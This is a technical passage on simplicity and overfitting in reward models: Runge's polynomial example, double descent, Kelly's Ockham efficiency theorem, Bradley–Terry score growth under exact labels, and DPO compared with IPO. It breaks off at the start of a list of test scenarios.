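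Within the one-feature class, this misfit looks like noise, but the remedy is a richer model rather than a simpler one. The disagreement always falls on the same pair, and a model that adds up all three features removes it. If the disagreement were real noise, the richer model would have no further structure to capture. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about scientific models in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* Constraints help when they rest on reliable assumptions, but a wrong constraint prevents the model from capturing the structure in the data and can even produce patterns that are not there. They cite simple models of brain activity that show oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly.

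A flexible class can also misfit exact data, with worse results. The mathematician Carl Runge published the standard example in 1901. Suppose an answer's true score is 1/(1 + 25x²), where x is a single quantity scaled to run from −1 to 1. The best answer, at x = 0, scores 1, and the answers at either end score about 0.04. The labeller reports the exact score at 11 evenly spaced points, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Only one polynomial of degree 10 or less passes through all 11 points.

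This polynomial is fairly accurate in the middle, but between the last two points at each end it swings far from the true score. At x = ±0.94 it gives a score of 1.96, whereas the true score is 0.04. The polynomial scores the best answer at only 1, so a policy trained to maximise the fitted score would choose one of the worst answers instead.

A polynomial of degree 4, fitted to the same 11 values by least squares, passes through none of them. Its largest error is only 0.35, and its root-mean-square error over the whole range is 0.14, compared with 0.58 for degree 10. Its maximum is at x = 0, so a policy that maximised it would find the best answer. The simpler model generalises better here even though the data contain no noise.

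Choosing different answers to label can also reduce the error, without a simpler model. If the labeller reports the score at 11 points spaced more closely near the ends (0, ±0.28, ±0.54, ±0.76, ±0.91 and ±0.99), the degree-10 polynomial through them is off by at most about 0.11. The number of exact values and the class of models are the same as before, but the flexible model is now more accurate than the degree-4 one was.

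### Fitting every label and still predicting well

Many neural networks have enough capacity to fit almost any training data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and others replaced the labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly, but they failed on new images. When trained on the original labels, the same networks did well on new images, and only slightly worse with the usual regularisers switched off. This class of networks is clearly too flexible for capacity bounds to explain why it generalised well.

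Fitting every training label perfectly is called interpolation. In the classical picture, error on new cases first falls and then rises as a class of models becomes more flexible. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and others drew attention to double descent, in which error can fall again after peaking near the interpolation threshold, where the class is just large enough to fit every label. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with data generated from a cubic curve. Polynomials of degree 3 and 1,000 both predict well, while those of degree 1 and 20 do not.

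The peak arises because only one set of weights fits all the labels at the threshold, and those weights may be extreme. Beyond the threshold, many sets fit the labels, and the fitting method can find one with small weights.

For linear models, we can calculate how label noise affects the peak. Suppose a labeller rates 100 answers, and her true score for each answer is a weighted sum of 20 features, with a variance of 1. The reward model uses those 20 features and a varying number of irrelevant ones, all independent and normally distributed. It fits the ratings by least squares and, when several sets of weights fit perfectly, takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. The table gives the expected squared difference between the model's score and the labeller's true score on a new answer. A model that gave every answer the average score would have an error of 1.

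| Features in the model | Exact ratings | Ratings with noise of variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 98 | 0 | 24.5 |
| 102 | 0.02 | 25.0 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The noise causes the whole peak. With exact ratings, irrelevant features don't increase the error until the features outnumber the ratings. After that the error rises steadily, because the ratings no longer determine the weights.

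A peak can still appear when the ratings are exact. Suppose the labeller makes no random errors but also cares about things missing from the model's inputs, and that these are independent of the visible features and contribute a variance of 0.25. Their contribution has the same effect on the model as noise, so the error on the visible part of the score is exactly as in the right-hand column. If a developer sees such a peak in a model trained on exact labels, missing features are a likely cause.

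The same thing happens if the labeller cares equally about 200 visible features and the model includes only some of them. With 100 exact ratings and a total variance of 1, a model with 50 of the features has an expected error of 1.5. With 98 features the error is about 50, and with all 200 it is 0.5, so the largest model is the best here. Real reward models are neither linear nor fitted to independent features, so these calculations show the effects that noise and missing features can have, but not how large those effects will be in practice.

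Exact labels also remove an obstacle to explaining interpolation. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if even the best possible model gets a fraction q of noisy labels wrong, a model that fits all its training labels will get at least a fraction q of new ones wrong. The gap between its training error and its true error is then at least q however much data there is, so a bound that shrinks towards zero with more data cannot apply to it. When the labels are exact and the model class contains the labeller's rule, q is zero and a perfect fit no longer implies such a gap. The class may still be too large for a capacity bound to be useful.

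### Simple classes and simple models

Interpolation is usually said to work because training favours simple models among the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation has a gap. Classical theorems link the capacity of a model class to the difference between training error and true error, but the researchers know of no comparable theorem that links the simplicity of a single interpolating model to how well it generalises.

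A class of models can be small even if every model in it is complicated, and the classical guarantees still apply to it unchanged. The simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, as recoding the eight items showed. In their view, calling a property such as small weights "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

When the labeller in the table's 200-feature example cares about only 20 features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the 100 exact ratings. The set with the smallest sum of squared weights has an expected error of 0.5. The set that uses the fewest features is the labeller's own, so its error is zero. Each is the simplest model that fits the data, but by a different measure of simplicity. Which measure works better depends on whether the labeller cares about a few features or a little about everything, and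 we can't tell that from the perfect fit.

Some bounds may seem to fill the gap, including the one from Wilson quoted earlier, which gives each hypothesis its own limit. It also has a sharper version for hypotheses that fit every label:

error on new pairs ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 400 exact comparisons, this lowers the limit for "feature 1 is good" from 8.3% to 1.4%, and the limit for any particular ranking of the eight items from 13.4% to 3.6%. But each limit depends on the hypothesis's prior probability. A complicated rule with a prior probability of 1/12 would have the same 1.4% limit. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about the best-known bounds of this type, which are tight only if the prior gives high probability to models that fit the data.

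They consider several ways of closing the gap, without endorsing any. The boldest is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for instance, proposes that induction rests on a basic principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They find the general assumption hard to believe. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but then we cannot also use that assumption to explain the success.

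The data may also be simple because of how people collect, classify and organise them. This explanation seems promising for reward models because labellers often follow written guidelines and an automatic checker is itself a program, so some patterns in the labels are simple by design. But this would only explain why a simple model predicts the labels. If the guidelines or the program leave out something important, the simple pattern will leave it out too.

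One can more modestly defend the preference for simplicity one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that real images have special statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Damien Teney and others found that the simplicity bias of standard networks suits image classification but not, for example, tables of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues see this approach as something of a retreat because it gives up the generality of the classical theory. It may be enough for a developer, since the preference only has to suit one group of labellers.

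### Labellers with consistent biases

McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, applies the distinction between noise and systematic bias to philosophy. Philosophers often defend their preference for simple theories by pointing to its success in science. McIntyre replies that it succeeds there largely because complex models fit noise that is irrelevant to prediction. When philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, McIntyre argues, the cause is usually a systematic bias, which parsimony does not reduce.

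Suppose a labeller compares 100 pairs, each with one correct answer and one wrong one, and marks the wrong answer as better in 10 of them. A simple preference predictor uses only correctness, while a more complex one also has a weight for how confident the answer sounds. If the 10 errors are random, the extra weight will raise the log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average. Akaike's penalty for one parameter is 1, so his criterion will usually favour the simple predictor, which is the right choice here.

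Now suppose the labeller is consistent and marks the wrong answer as better exactly when it sounds more confident than the correct one. The simple predictor still gets 10 labels wrong, and its log-likelihood is −32.5. The complex predictor can fit every label, which raises the log-likelihood by almost 32.5 for the same penalty of 1, so Akaike's criterion now strongly favours it. It would also be more accurate on held-out labels from the same labeller, at 100% against about 90%. But it scores the wrong answer higher in one pair out of ten, which the simple predictor never does.

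The penalty for complexity does not protect against this bias, because the bias is a real pattern in the labels and every comparison adds evidence for it. The developer could prevent the problem by leaving confidence out of the model's inputs, but would need to know that confidence should not count, and cannot learn this from the labels.

The capacity bounds have the same limitation, because they bound only the model's disagreement with the labeller. If she is wrong about 10% of pairs, a model that satisfies the 1.7% bound may be wrong about 8.3% to 11.7% of them. Further exact labels from her will only bring the model's error rate closer to 10%.

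## The convergence explanation, played out on a reward with hidden features

Kelly's explanation needs neither a prior, as the Bayesian explanation does, nor randomly drawn pairs, as the capacity bounds do. It belongs to formal learning theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes as assessing dispositions for forming beliefs. The theory therefore evaluates methods rather than individual hypotheses, where a method is a rule for what to output after each possible body of evidence. The basic requirement is that a method converge, which means that whatever the truth is, the method must eventually output it and keep outputting it.

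Requiring a learner to converge to the truth doesn't by itself favour simplicity. A learner could start with a complicated hypothesis, hold it for a thousand comparisons, switch to a simpler one if nothing had supported it, and still reach the truth. *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly, 2005) argues that this kind of success shows only that a simplicity bias can be corrected, not that it helps. Kelly therefore ranks convergent methods by how directly they reach the truth, and above all by how many retractions they may need in the worst case. He compares this to a small-town resident who sends every lost traveller to the same motorway entrance without knowing where they live. Those who ignore her risk having to make a U-turn before their real journey begins.

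### A labeller whose preferences can surprise the learner

Kelly's simplest example is a device that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. The investigator has to determine the total, but nothing indicates when the device will stop.

A labeller's preferences can pose the same problem. Suppose answers have an unlimited list of yes-or-no features, and the score she gives an answer depends on a finite but unknown set of them. She compares pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ in one feature, and either marks the better one or declares a tie. Her labels are exact. The learner has to name the features that matter, meaning those that change her score in at least one context (a prompt together with the answer's other features).

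A single strict preference proves that a feature matters, and no later label can reverse this. But a tie shows only that the feature makes no difference in that context. For example, politeness might matter only when the user is upset, and the labeller may not have seen such a prompt yet. Because the number of contexts is unlimited, no number of ties can prove that a feature is irrelevant.

The game depends on two assumptions. The labeller must be free to declare ties, because if she had to choose between equally good answers, her choice would make an irrelevant feature look relevant. Every feature that matters must also become apparent eventually, because otherwise no method could be guaranteed to reach the truth.

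Kelly defines simplicity by the difference between what preferences can prove and what ties can prove. A labeller who cares about three features can look like one who cares about only two for any length of time, but the reverse is impossible. The forum post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* describes this as camouflage. In this game, the complexity of a possible labeller is the number of features that matter to her but that the evidence so far has not revealed.

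Background knowledge can change the complexity. If the developer knows that either politeness and brevity both matter or neither does, a labeller who cares about correctness, politeness and brevity starts with a complexity of two, because she can surprise the learner only twice. Once the learner finds that politeness matters, it can name brevity as well.

Two learners without such knowledge both start by saying that no feature matters. The cautious learner names only the features that have appeared so far. The hasty learner does the same until the second feature appears, then guesses that a third matters too.

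| What the labels have shown | Cautious learner | Hasty learner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | no features | no features |
| Correctness matters | correctness | correctness |
| Politeness matters too | correctness, politeness | correctness, politeness, brevity |
| A long run of ties | no change | correctness, politeness |
| Brevity matters too | all three | all three |
| Changes of mind | 3 | 4 |

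The hasty learner is right that the labeller cares about brevity, but it still changes its hypothesis one more time than the cautious learner. It had to drop brevity during the ties, because otherwise it would never have found the correct reward for a labeller who cared only about correctness and politeness.

This game is only an illustration. Kelly and his colleagues apply the theorem to problems such as finding the form of a polynomial law or a network of causes, and developers do not train reward models by announcing lists of features. The pairs of answers they use also tend to differ in many features at once. Suppose the labeller prefers an answer that is both shorter and politer, and no earlier comparison has shown that either feature matters. At least one of them does, but "brevity" and "politeness" are equally simple explanations. Kelly's rule in such cases is to suspend judgement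 until there is enough evidence to choose between them, because a learner who guesses "brevity" may have to change to "politeness". A reward model cannot suspend judgement, because it has to score every answer.

### The efficiency theorem

The cautious learner follows two rules. The first, Kelly's version of Ockham's razor, lets it announce either the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence or nothing. The second, which Kelly calls stalwartness, is to keep that hypothesis as long as it remains the simplest such hypothesis.

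Kelly judges a method by how many false answers it gives, how many answers it retracts, and how late the retractions come. He compares methods by their worst case at each level of complexity separately, and only with methods that have given the same answers so far, because past answers can't be changed. A method is efficient if no convergent rival has a better worst case at any level. Kelly's theorem is that a convergent method is efficient from some point onwards if and only if it follows both rules from that point onwards. If it ever breaks either rule, some rival has a better worst case at every level.

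To see why, suppose an adversary decides what the labeller cares about as the game goes on, and only has to stay consistent with the labels already given. Suppose also that n more features will turn out to matter.

- A learner who follows both rules retracts only when a new feature shows itself, so it makes at most n retractions.
- The adversary can make any convergent learner retract at least n times. The labeller keeps declaring ties until the learner names exactly the features shown so far. It must do so eventually, because those may be the only features that matter. The adversary then reveals another feature and waits again.
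- If the learner names any other list, the adversary waits for it to return to the features already shown, which costs one retraction. The remaining n features then cost at least n more, for a total of at least n + 1.
- If the learner drops the simplest hypothesis without cause, that is already one retraction. It must eventually come back, and the total is again at least n + 1.

The argument uses no probabilities, and it applies even if the truth is very complex. *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* (Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, 2010) adds that if only the number of retractions matters, a learner that has already jumped ahead has no reason to go back early, since the retraction counts the same whenever it happens. If later retractions are worse, the learner should go back immediately. Later retractions are usually worse for a developer, who will have trained more policies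 on the mistaken reward by then.

### When jumping ahead pays

If the effect of brevity appears in the very next comparison, the hasty learner is lucky and will have changed its mind only twice, against three times for the cautious learner. Kelly therefore accepts that his razor is not the best method in every case. It doesn't have the best overall worst case either, because every method's worst case is infinite when the number of features is unlimited. Its advantage appears only when we compare worst cases level by level.

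The cautious learner's advantage can also disappear when we consider averages instead of worst cases. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that no further feature matters, a 60% chance that one will appear within the next 1,000 comparisons, and a 10% chance that one will appear later. The cautious learner starts with "no further feature matters" and retracts if one appears, so its expected number of retractions is 0.7. The hasty learner starts with the opposite answer and switches after 1,000 comparisons without a new feature. It retracts once if no further feature matters and twice if one appears late, so its expected number is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If we swap the 30% and the 60%, the expected number is 0.4 for the cautious learner and 0.8 for the hasty one.

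Kelly uses this calculation to argue that Bayesians must either assume that the simple answer is probable or reject the razor. But a developer who has worked with many labellers may have good evidence that more features usually turn up, and so little reason to plan for an adversary. A commenter on the forum post similarly objects that the game seems designed to make this strategy optimal, because it assumes a maximally adversarial nature. The theorem is most useful to someone who has no idea how complex the truth is.

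### Random learners and noisy labels

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that a learner who chooses hypotheses at random cannot beat the cautious learner. They considered random choice because, in games such as rock-paper-scissors, it gives a player a better worst case than always making the same choice. The result holds whether they count retractions by their expected number or by the total fall in the probability of announcing each answer. The adversary waits until the learner is almost certain to name exactly the features shown, and then reveals another.

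Randomness can even add retractions. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to announce the simplest hypothesis or suspend judgement. At each toss after the first, it has a one-in-four chance of dropping an answer it has just given. Over a hundred tosses, this would add about 25 retractions on average, even though no new feature has appeared.

This result is relevant to reward models because their training is usually partly random, for example in the initial weights and the order of the examples. However, the theorem still assumes exact evidence.

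When labels are noisy, a strict preference may be an accident, so no finite set of labels rules out any hypothesis, and "no features matter" would always be the simplest one consistent with the data. Kelly and Genin, in *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*, therefore replace the rule of choosing the simplest consistent hypothesis with a limit on error. At every sample size, the chance of choosing a hypothesis more complex than the truth must be at most some small number α. They show that a method must meet this limit to avoid cycles of a corresponding size, in which it becomes likely to give one answer, then another, then the first again. But they only conjecture, with support from simulations, that methods without such cycles exist for every solvable question, once suitably refined, so the case for the razor is less complete with noise than without it.

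Noise can also keep a feature hidden. With exact labels, even a tiny effect on the score produces a strict preference as soon as the right context comes up. Suppose instead that the labels are noisy, and the labeller picks the polite answer 51% of the time, against 50% if politeness made no difference. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would need about 32,500 comparisons to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect. The number of comparisons needed grows without limit as the effect shrinks.

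Kelly gives an example with two quantities whose true values are 0.05 and 0.005. He applies the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises extra parameters. At about 200 observations, it starts to favour the answer that both quantities are zero. At about 30,000, it switches to the answer that only one is zero, and it selects the true answer, that neither is zero, only when the observations number in the millions. Its answers change in order of increasing complexity, as his account recommends, but they remain false for a very long time.

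### How the question changes the answer

Kelly's measure of simplicity doesn't change when the data are recoded, but it does depend on which question the learner has to answer. In the eight-item case, a labeller who cares only about old feature 1 cares about all three new features, because switching any one of them changes old feature 1. A learner asked which old features matter to the labeller needs one retraction, while a learner asked which new features matter may need three.

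The discussion under the forum post contains a sharper example. Suppose Kelly's device has emitted a particle every ten seconds for the last million seconds. A critic points out that Kelly's razor does not support the seemingly reasonable prediction that another will appear in ten seconds. According to the discussion, Kelly accepts that his razor provides no guidance in a version where the investigator must also report when each particle will appear. A defender replies that the razor does support the intuitive answer if the question is whether the device always emits a particle every ten seconds. "Always" is the simpler answer because a device that only sometimes does so can imitate one that always does, but not the reverse.

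Similarly, suppose a labeller has preferred the shorter answer in each of 10,000 contexts. A learner trying to find which features matter identifies brevity, but doesn't predict her choice in the next context, where she might prefer the longer answer. If the learner is instead testing whether she always prefers the shorter answer, the simplest hypothesis is that she does, until a counterexample appears.

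Kelly regards this dependence as a strength, because efficiency in computer science is also relative to a problem and because his account explains why statisticians treat a precise, refutable hypothesis as the default. This reply is fair if the investigator already has a question. But a developer who wants accurate scores has not chosen between these two, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

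### Using the current hypothesis to score new answers

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, makes the objection that matters most for reward models. People stake their lives on the predictions of well-tested theories, for instance when they board an aircraft. Some rival theory always fits all the evidence so far but implies that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If we reject the rival because it is less simple, then a justification of simplicity should give us some confidence that the aircraft will stay up. Kelly's justification concerns only the number of retractions in the long run, so Fitzpatrick argues that, as far as the theorem goes, the simplest theory may predict no better than one picked at random from all those that fit.

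Fitzpatrick considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. The first is that nothing better is available, because nobody has solved the problem of induction and attempts to connect simplicity directly with truth have been circular. He answers that prediction is so central to science that an account without it is inadequate. The second is that a learner could adopt degrees of belief because they help it converge efficiently, and then use them as a measure of confidence. But those degrees of belief would be justified only as a means to long-run convergence, so they would give no reason to expect accurate predictions in the short run.

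Fitzpatrick seems right about this, and his objection applies directly to a reward model that a developer has to use after finitely many labels. In the hidden-features game, exact labels guarantee that every feature on the cautious learner's list matters at every stage. But the theorem does not limit how many other features are missing, or how often they would change the labeller's choice. If politeness to upset users is not yet on the list, a policy trained on that list is not rewarded for it.

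The theorem also doesn't show how soon the list will be complete. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson note that if even one more feature has yet to appear, every convergent method, including those that follow the razor, can give arbitrarily many false answers in the worst case. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's who is sympathetic to his approach, writes in an online notebook on Occam's razor that he finds the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling. He expects that this can be fixed.

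Further assumptions can provide the missing confidence. Fitzpatrick allows that if the evidence rules out all but one of the admissible hypotheses, we can trust the remaining one as far as we trust the list. This happened with the six one-feature reward models. Random sampling can also help. If the learner fixes its list and 1,000 fresh pairs then drawn at random reveal no feature outside it, the developer can be 95% confident that features outside the list decide fewer than 0.3% of pairs from that source. But the hasty learner's longer list would pass the same test, so this confidence comes from the sampling and not from simplicity.

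Convergence in Kelly's sense also differs from the convergence engineers look for in training. An optimiser converges when the weights stop changing on a fixed set of labels, even if the model relies on the wrong features. Kelly's learner converges when its answer is true and stops changing as new labels keep arriving. Either kind of convergence can happen without the other. With exact labels, for instance, the weights may keep growing long after the ranking has settled.

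A developer could look for something like retractions by refitting a reward model after each batch of labels and counting how often it reverses its preference within each of a fixed set of pairs, especially when it later reverses back. The count would measure the model's stability, but an average over ordinary labellers would not test the theorem, which concerns only the worst case.

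## Exact preferences and the Bradley–Terry loss: why scores grow without limit

When every label is exact, a reward model's scores can keep growing after its ranking has settled. No finite score gap gives a Bradley–Terry probability of one, so when the labels always prefer the same option, a wider gap always fits them slightly better.

### One pair with a constant winner

Let d be the score of answer a minus the score of answer b, and suppose the labeller always chooses a. The logistic loss on this pair and its slope are

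L(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d)),

L′(d) = −1 / (1 + e^d).

The slope is negative at every finite d, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. It approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite gap is optimal.

The growth slows as training continues. If gradient descent adjusts the gap d directly, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, d is about 4.6 after 1,000 steps and 11.5 after a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3.

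A labeller who sometimes chooses b puts a limit on the gap. If she chooses a in a fraction p of comparisons, the average loss is lowest at a gap of d = ln(p/(1 − p)). This gap is 1.1 when p is 75%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, and it becomes infinite at 100%.

The same thing happens with many pairs if some set of weights in a linear reward model ranks every training pair correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers every loss. Such data are called linearly separable. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that, for separable data, gradient descent with small enough steps drives the training loss to zero, and the weights and all the training gaps to infinity.

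Noisy labels can be separable too, because a flexible enough model can fit them perfectly, including the mistakes. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, point out that the usual loss sets a target probability of 1 for every labelled pair, which requires an infinite gap between the two scores. Noise therefore limits the scores only when the model cannot fit it, for instance when the same pair has received conflicting labels. With exact labels, the scores have no such limit, even in a small class of models, if the class contains the labeller's rule.

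### Two ways to get a finite gap

Label smoothing lowers the target probability from 1 to, say, 0.9. The loss becomes

0.9 ln(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^d),

which is lowest at d = ln 9, or about 2.2. A developer who flipped 10% of the labels at random would get the same loss on average. Smoothing thus gives the Bradley–Terry model the noise it assumes, although the labeller made no mistakes.

The developer can instead keep the exact target and add a penalty of ½λd². The best gap then satisfies 1/(1 + e^d) = λd, which gives about 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01. Apart from a constant, this penalty is the negative logarithm of a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, so these are the most probable gaps for a Bayesian with that prior.

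With smoothing, the optimal score gap is 2.2 whether the labeller chooses a once or ten times in a row. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 on the summed loss, it rises from 1.63 after one choice to 3.36 after ten, and further choices of a raise it without limit. Under both remedies, the gap's size depends on a setting the developer chose, because the labels contain no information about that size.

### The widest margin

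The weights never stop growing, but a linear model's ranking depends on their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction with the widest margin. The margin is the smallest gap on any training pair divided by the length of the weight vector. The widest-margin direction is also that of the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1.

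This happens because each pair's influence on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−gap). As the scores grow, the pairs with the smallest gaps increasingly dominate the updates, and the updates widen those gaps relative to the others.

In the eight-item case, for example, suppose each feature has a weight and the training data starts with two of the four comparisons: 111 beats 000 and 110 beats 001. The winner has features 1 and 2 both times, so the widest-margin solution weights them equally and ignores feature 3. It therefore scores 101 and 010 the same. If the labeller then prefers 101 to 010, the widest-margin solution puts all the weight on feature 1 and correctly predicts that 100 beats 011.

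Gradient descent thus favours small weights, though not few features, even with no penalty and no label noise. A model that used only feature 1 would also have fitted the first two comparisons, and it would have predicted the third correctly.

The direction also settles very slowly. Its distance from the limit typically shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so further training can improve the ranking long after the model has fitted every label. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, its error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

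The loss on held-out pairs rises because the score gaps grow on the pairs the model still misranks. If a reward model ranks 90 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, with gaps of the same size on all of them, its average loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the gap is ln 9, just as if 10% of the labels had been noisy. If the gaps grow to 10, the loss rises to 1.00 although the ranking has not changed. The best gap for new pairs therefore depends on how often the model misranks them, even if every label is exact.

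Stopping early keeps the weights small, much as a penalty does. In the one-pair example, with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent reaches the optimum for λ = 0.1 after about 57 steps and the optimum for λ = 0.01 after about 310. With many pairs, the direction of the weights is also still changing when training stops early. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the validation error, rather than the validation loss, to decide when to stop. A developer who needs realistic probabilities as well as a good ranking can train for longer and then divide every score by a constant chosen on held-out pairs.

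These results are exact only for linear models and some special cases of deep networks. They also depend on the optimiser. In a small example, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, did not converge to the same direction as gradient descent.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Developers usually train a policy to maximise its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved, and β sets how much this movement costs. For given scores s(y), the best policy is

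π(y) = π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) shows how Rafael Rafailov and others used this formula in 2023 to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for the score gives β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another:

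d = β [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))].

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this gap into the logistic loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this can overfit when preferences are deterministic. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) repeats the argument. If a always beats b, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between their scores. By the formula above, the trained policy's odds of giving a rather than b are the starting odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the gap. With a gap of 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises this multiplier from 2.7 to about 22,000. But with an infinite gap, the multiplier is infinite for any β, so the optimal policy never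 gives b, whatever the weight on the KL penalty and however strongly the starting policy favoured b.

A separate reward model provides some protection against overfitting. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats Azar and colleagues' point that removing the reward model also removes an important source of regularisation. Developers stop training a reward model while the gaps between its scores are still finite, so the KL penalty can balance them. However, Kim and colleagues note that the target of 1 makes separate reward models prone to overfitting too. Longer training also weakens the penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

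A developer with an exact checker may not need preference pairs. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, DPO's main downside is that it can only use preference data, whereas other methods can use any reward. If a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, the gap is always 1, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy.

### A loss with a finite target

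Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the score with the probability that an answer beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that DPO and IPO both maximise a function of a preference probability q, minus a KL penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, DPO's function is ln(q/(1 − q)), which has no upper limit, while IPO's is q itself. Raising q from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to DPO's function but only 0.009 to IPO's.

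For each labelled pair, the IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the weight on the KL penalty and h is the expression in square brackets in the DPO formula. To see where the target comes from, suppose there are only two answers and the comparison policy gives each half the time. The constant winner then beats a random opponent with probability 0.75, counting a match against itself as half a win, and the loser does so with probability 0.25. The best policy divides this difference of 0.5 by τ, which gives 1/(2τ). For τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training multiplies the odds of a against b by e⁵, or about 148.

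The table shows the probability of giving a after training to the optimum, when a always wins and there are no other answers.

| Starting probability of a | DPO, any β | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99.3% | 62% |
| 1% | 100% | 60% | 1.6% |

With IPO, the penalty weight and the starting policy both matter again. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared answers, a and b, and not how far the trained policy is from the starting policy. A policy could give a third answer, which the labeller never compares, 99% of the time and still meet the target exactly if it kept the right odds between a and b.

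The practical evidence is mixed. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not. But when Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a set of responses rated by GPT-4, IPO scored 6.50 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark and DPO scored 7.40. One benchmark result doesn't settle which loss is better, but it shows that preventing infinite gaps is not enough to make a good policy.

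### Order without size

Choice frequencies show the size of a preference only relative to the labeller's randomness. If a labeller picks a over b 75% of the time, the score gap is about 1.1, but another labeller with the same values who is twice as consistent has a gap of 2.2 and picks a 90% of the time. Large gaps are also hard to measure. At a gap of 6.9, b wins only about once in 1,000 comparisons, so estimating the gap takes thousands of comparisons.

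The order of the scores is enough to pick the best of several answers, but their size matters when a policy takes risks. Suppose a cautious policy always gives an adequate answer, while a bold one gives an excellent answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. If the true scores are 10 for excellent, 8 for adequate and 0 for bad, the cautious policy is better because it averages 8 and the bold one averages 5. If the adequate answer scores only 2, the bold policy is better. An exact labeller gives the same labels in both cases.

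Training still produces a score for the adequate answer. If the reward model has a separate score for each of the three answers, the widest-margin solution puts the adequate one exactly halfway, which makes the two policies look equally good. IPO also puts it halfway if the labeller compares all three pairs equally often, and with τ = 0.1 it places neighbouring answers 3.3 apart. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes the related criticism that IPO uses the same target for every pair, and so pushes too hard on close pairs and too little on clear ones.

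The size of the scores also matters when a developer combines them with another term, such as a KL penalty or the scores of a second reward model. For example, if a helpfulness model and a safety model are both trained on exact labels and their scores are added, the one with more training may count for more simply because its scores have had longer to grow.

Kim and colleagues supply the missing information with ratings. If the two answers' ratings differ by m, they set the target probability to 1/(1 + e^(−γm)), tuning γ on validation data. The target is near 0.5 for a close pair and near 1 for a clear one, but the score gap that matches the target is always finite. On RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better response, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 75.6, against 73.0 with ordinary DPO. On the conversation benchmark it scored 7.53 against 7.40 after training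 on UltraFeedback, and 7.23 against 6.49 after training on votes by Reddit users. These comparisons do not separate the benefit of finite targets from that of the extra information in the ratings. GPT-4 also graded the conversations, so the model trained on UltraFeedback may have learned something about the grader's preferences from the ratings.

### Hidden states and scores that sum to zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, examined whether growing scores harm a reward model's predictions. Their labels were exact. A gold reward model chose the better of two responses to each of 51,200 prompts, with responses from 17 language models. They tested the trained reward models in four scenarios:

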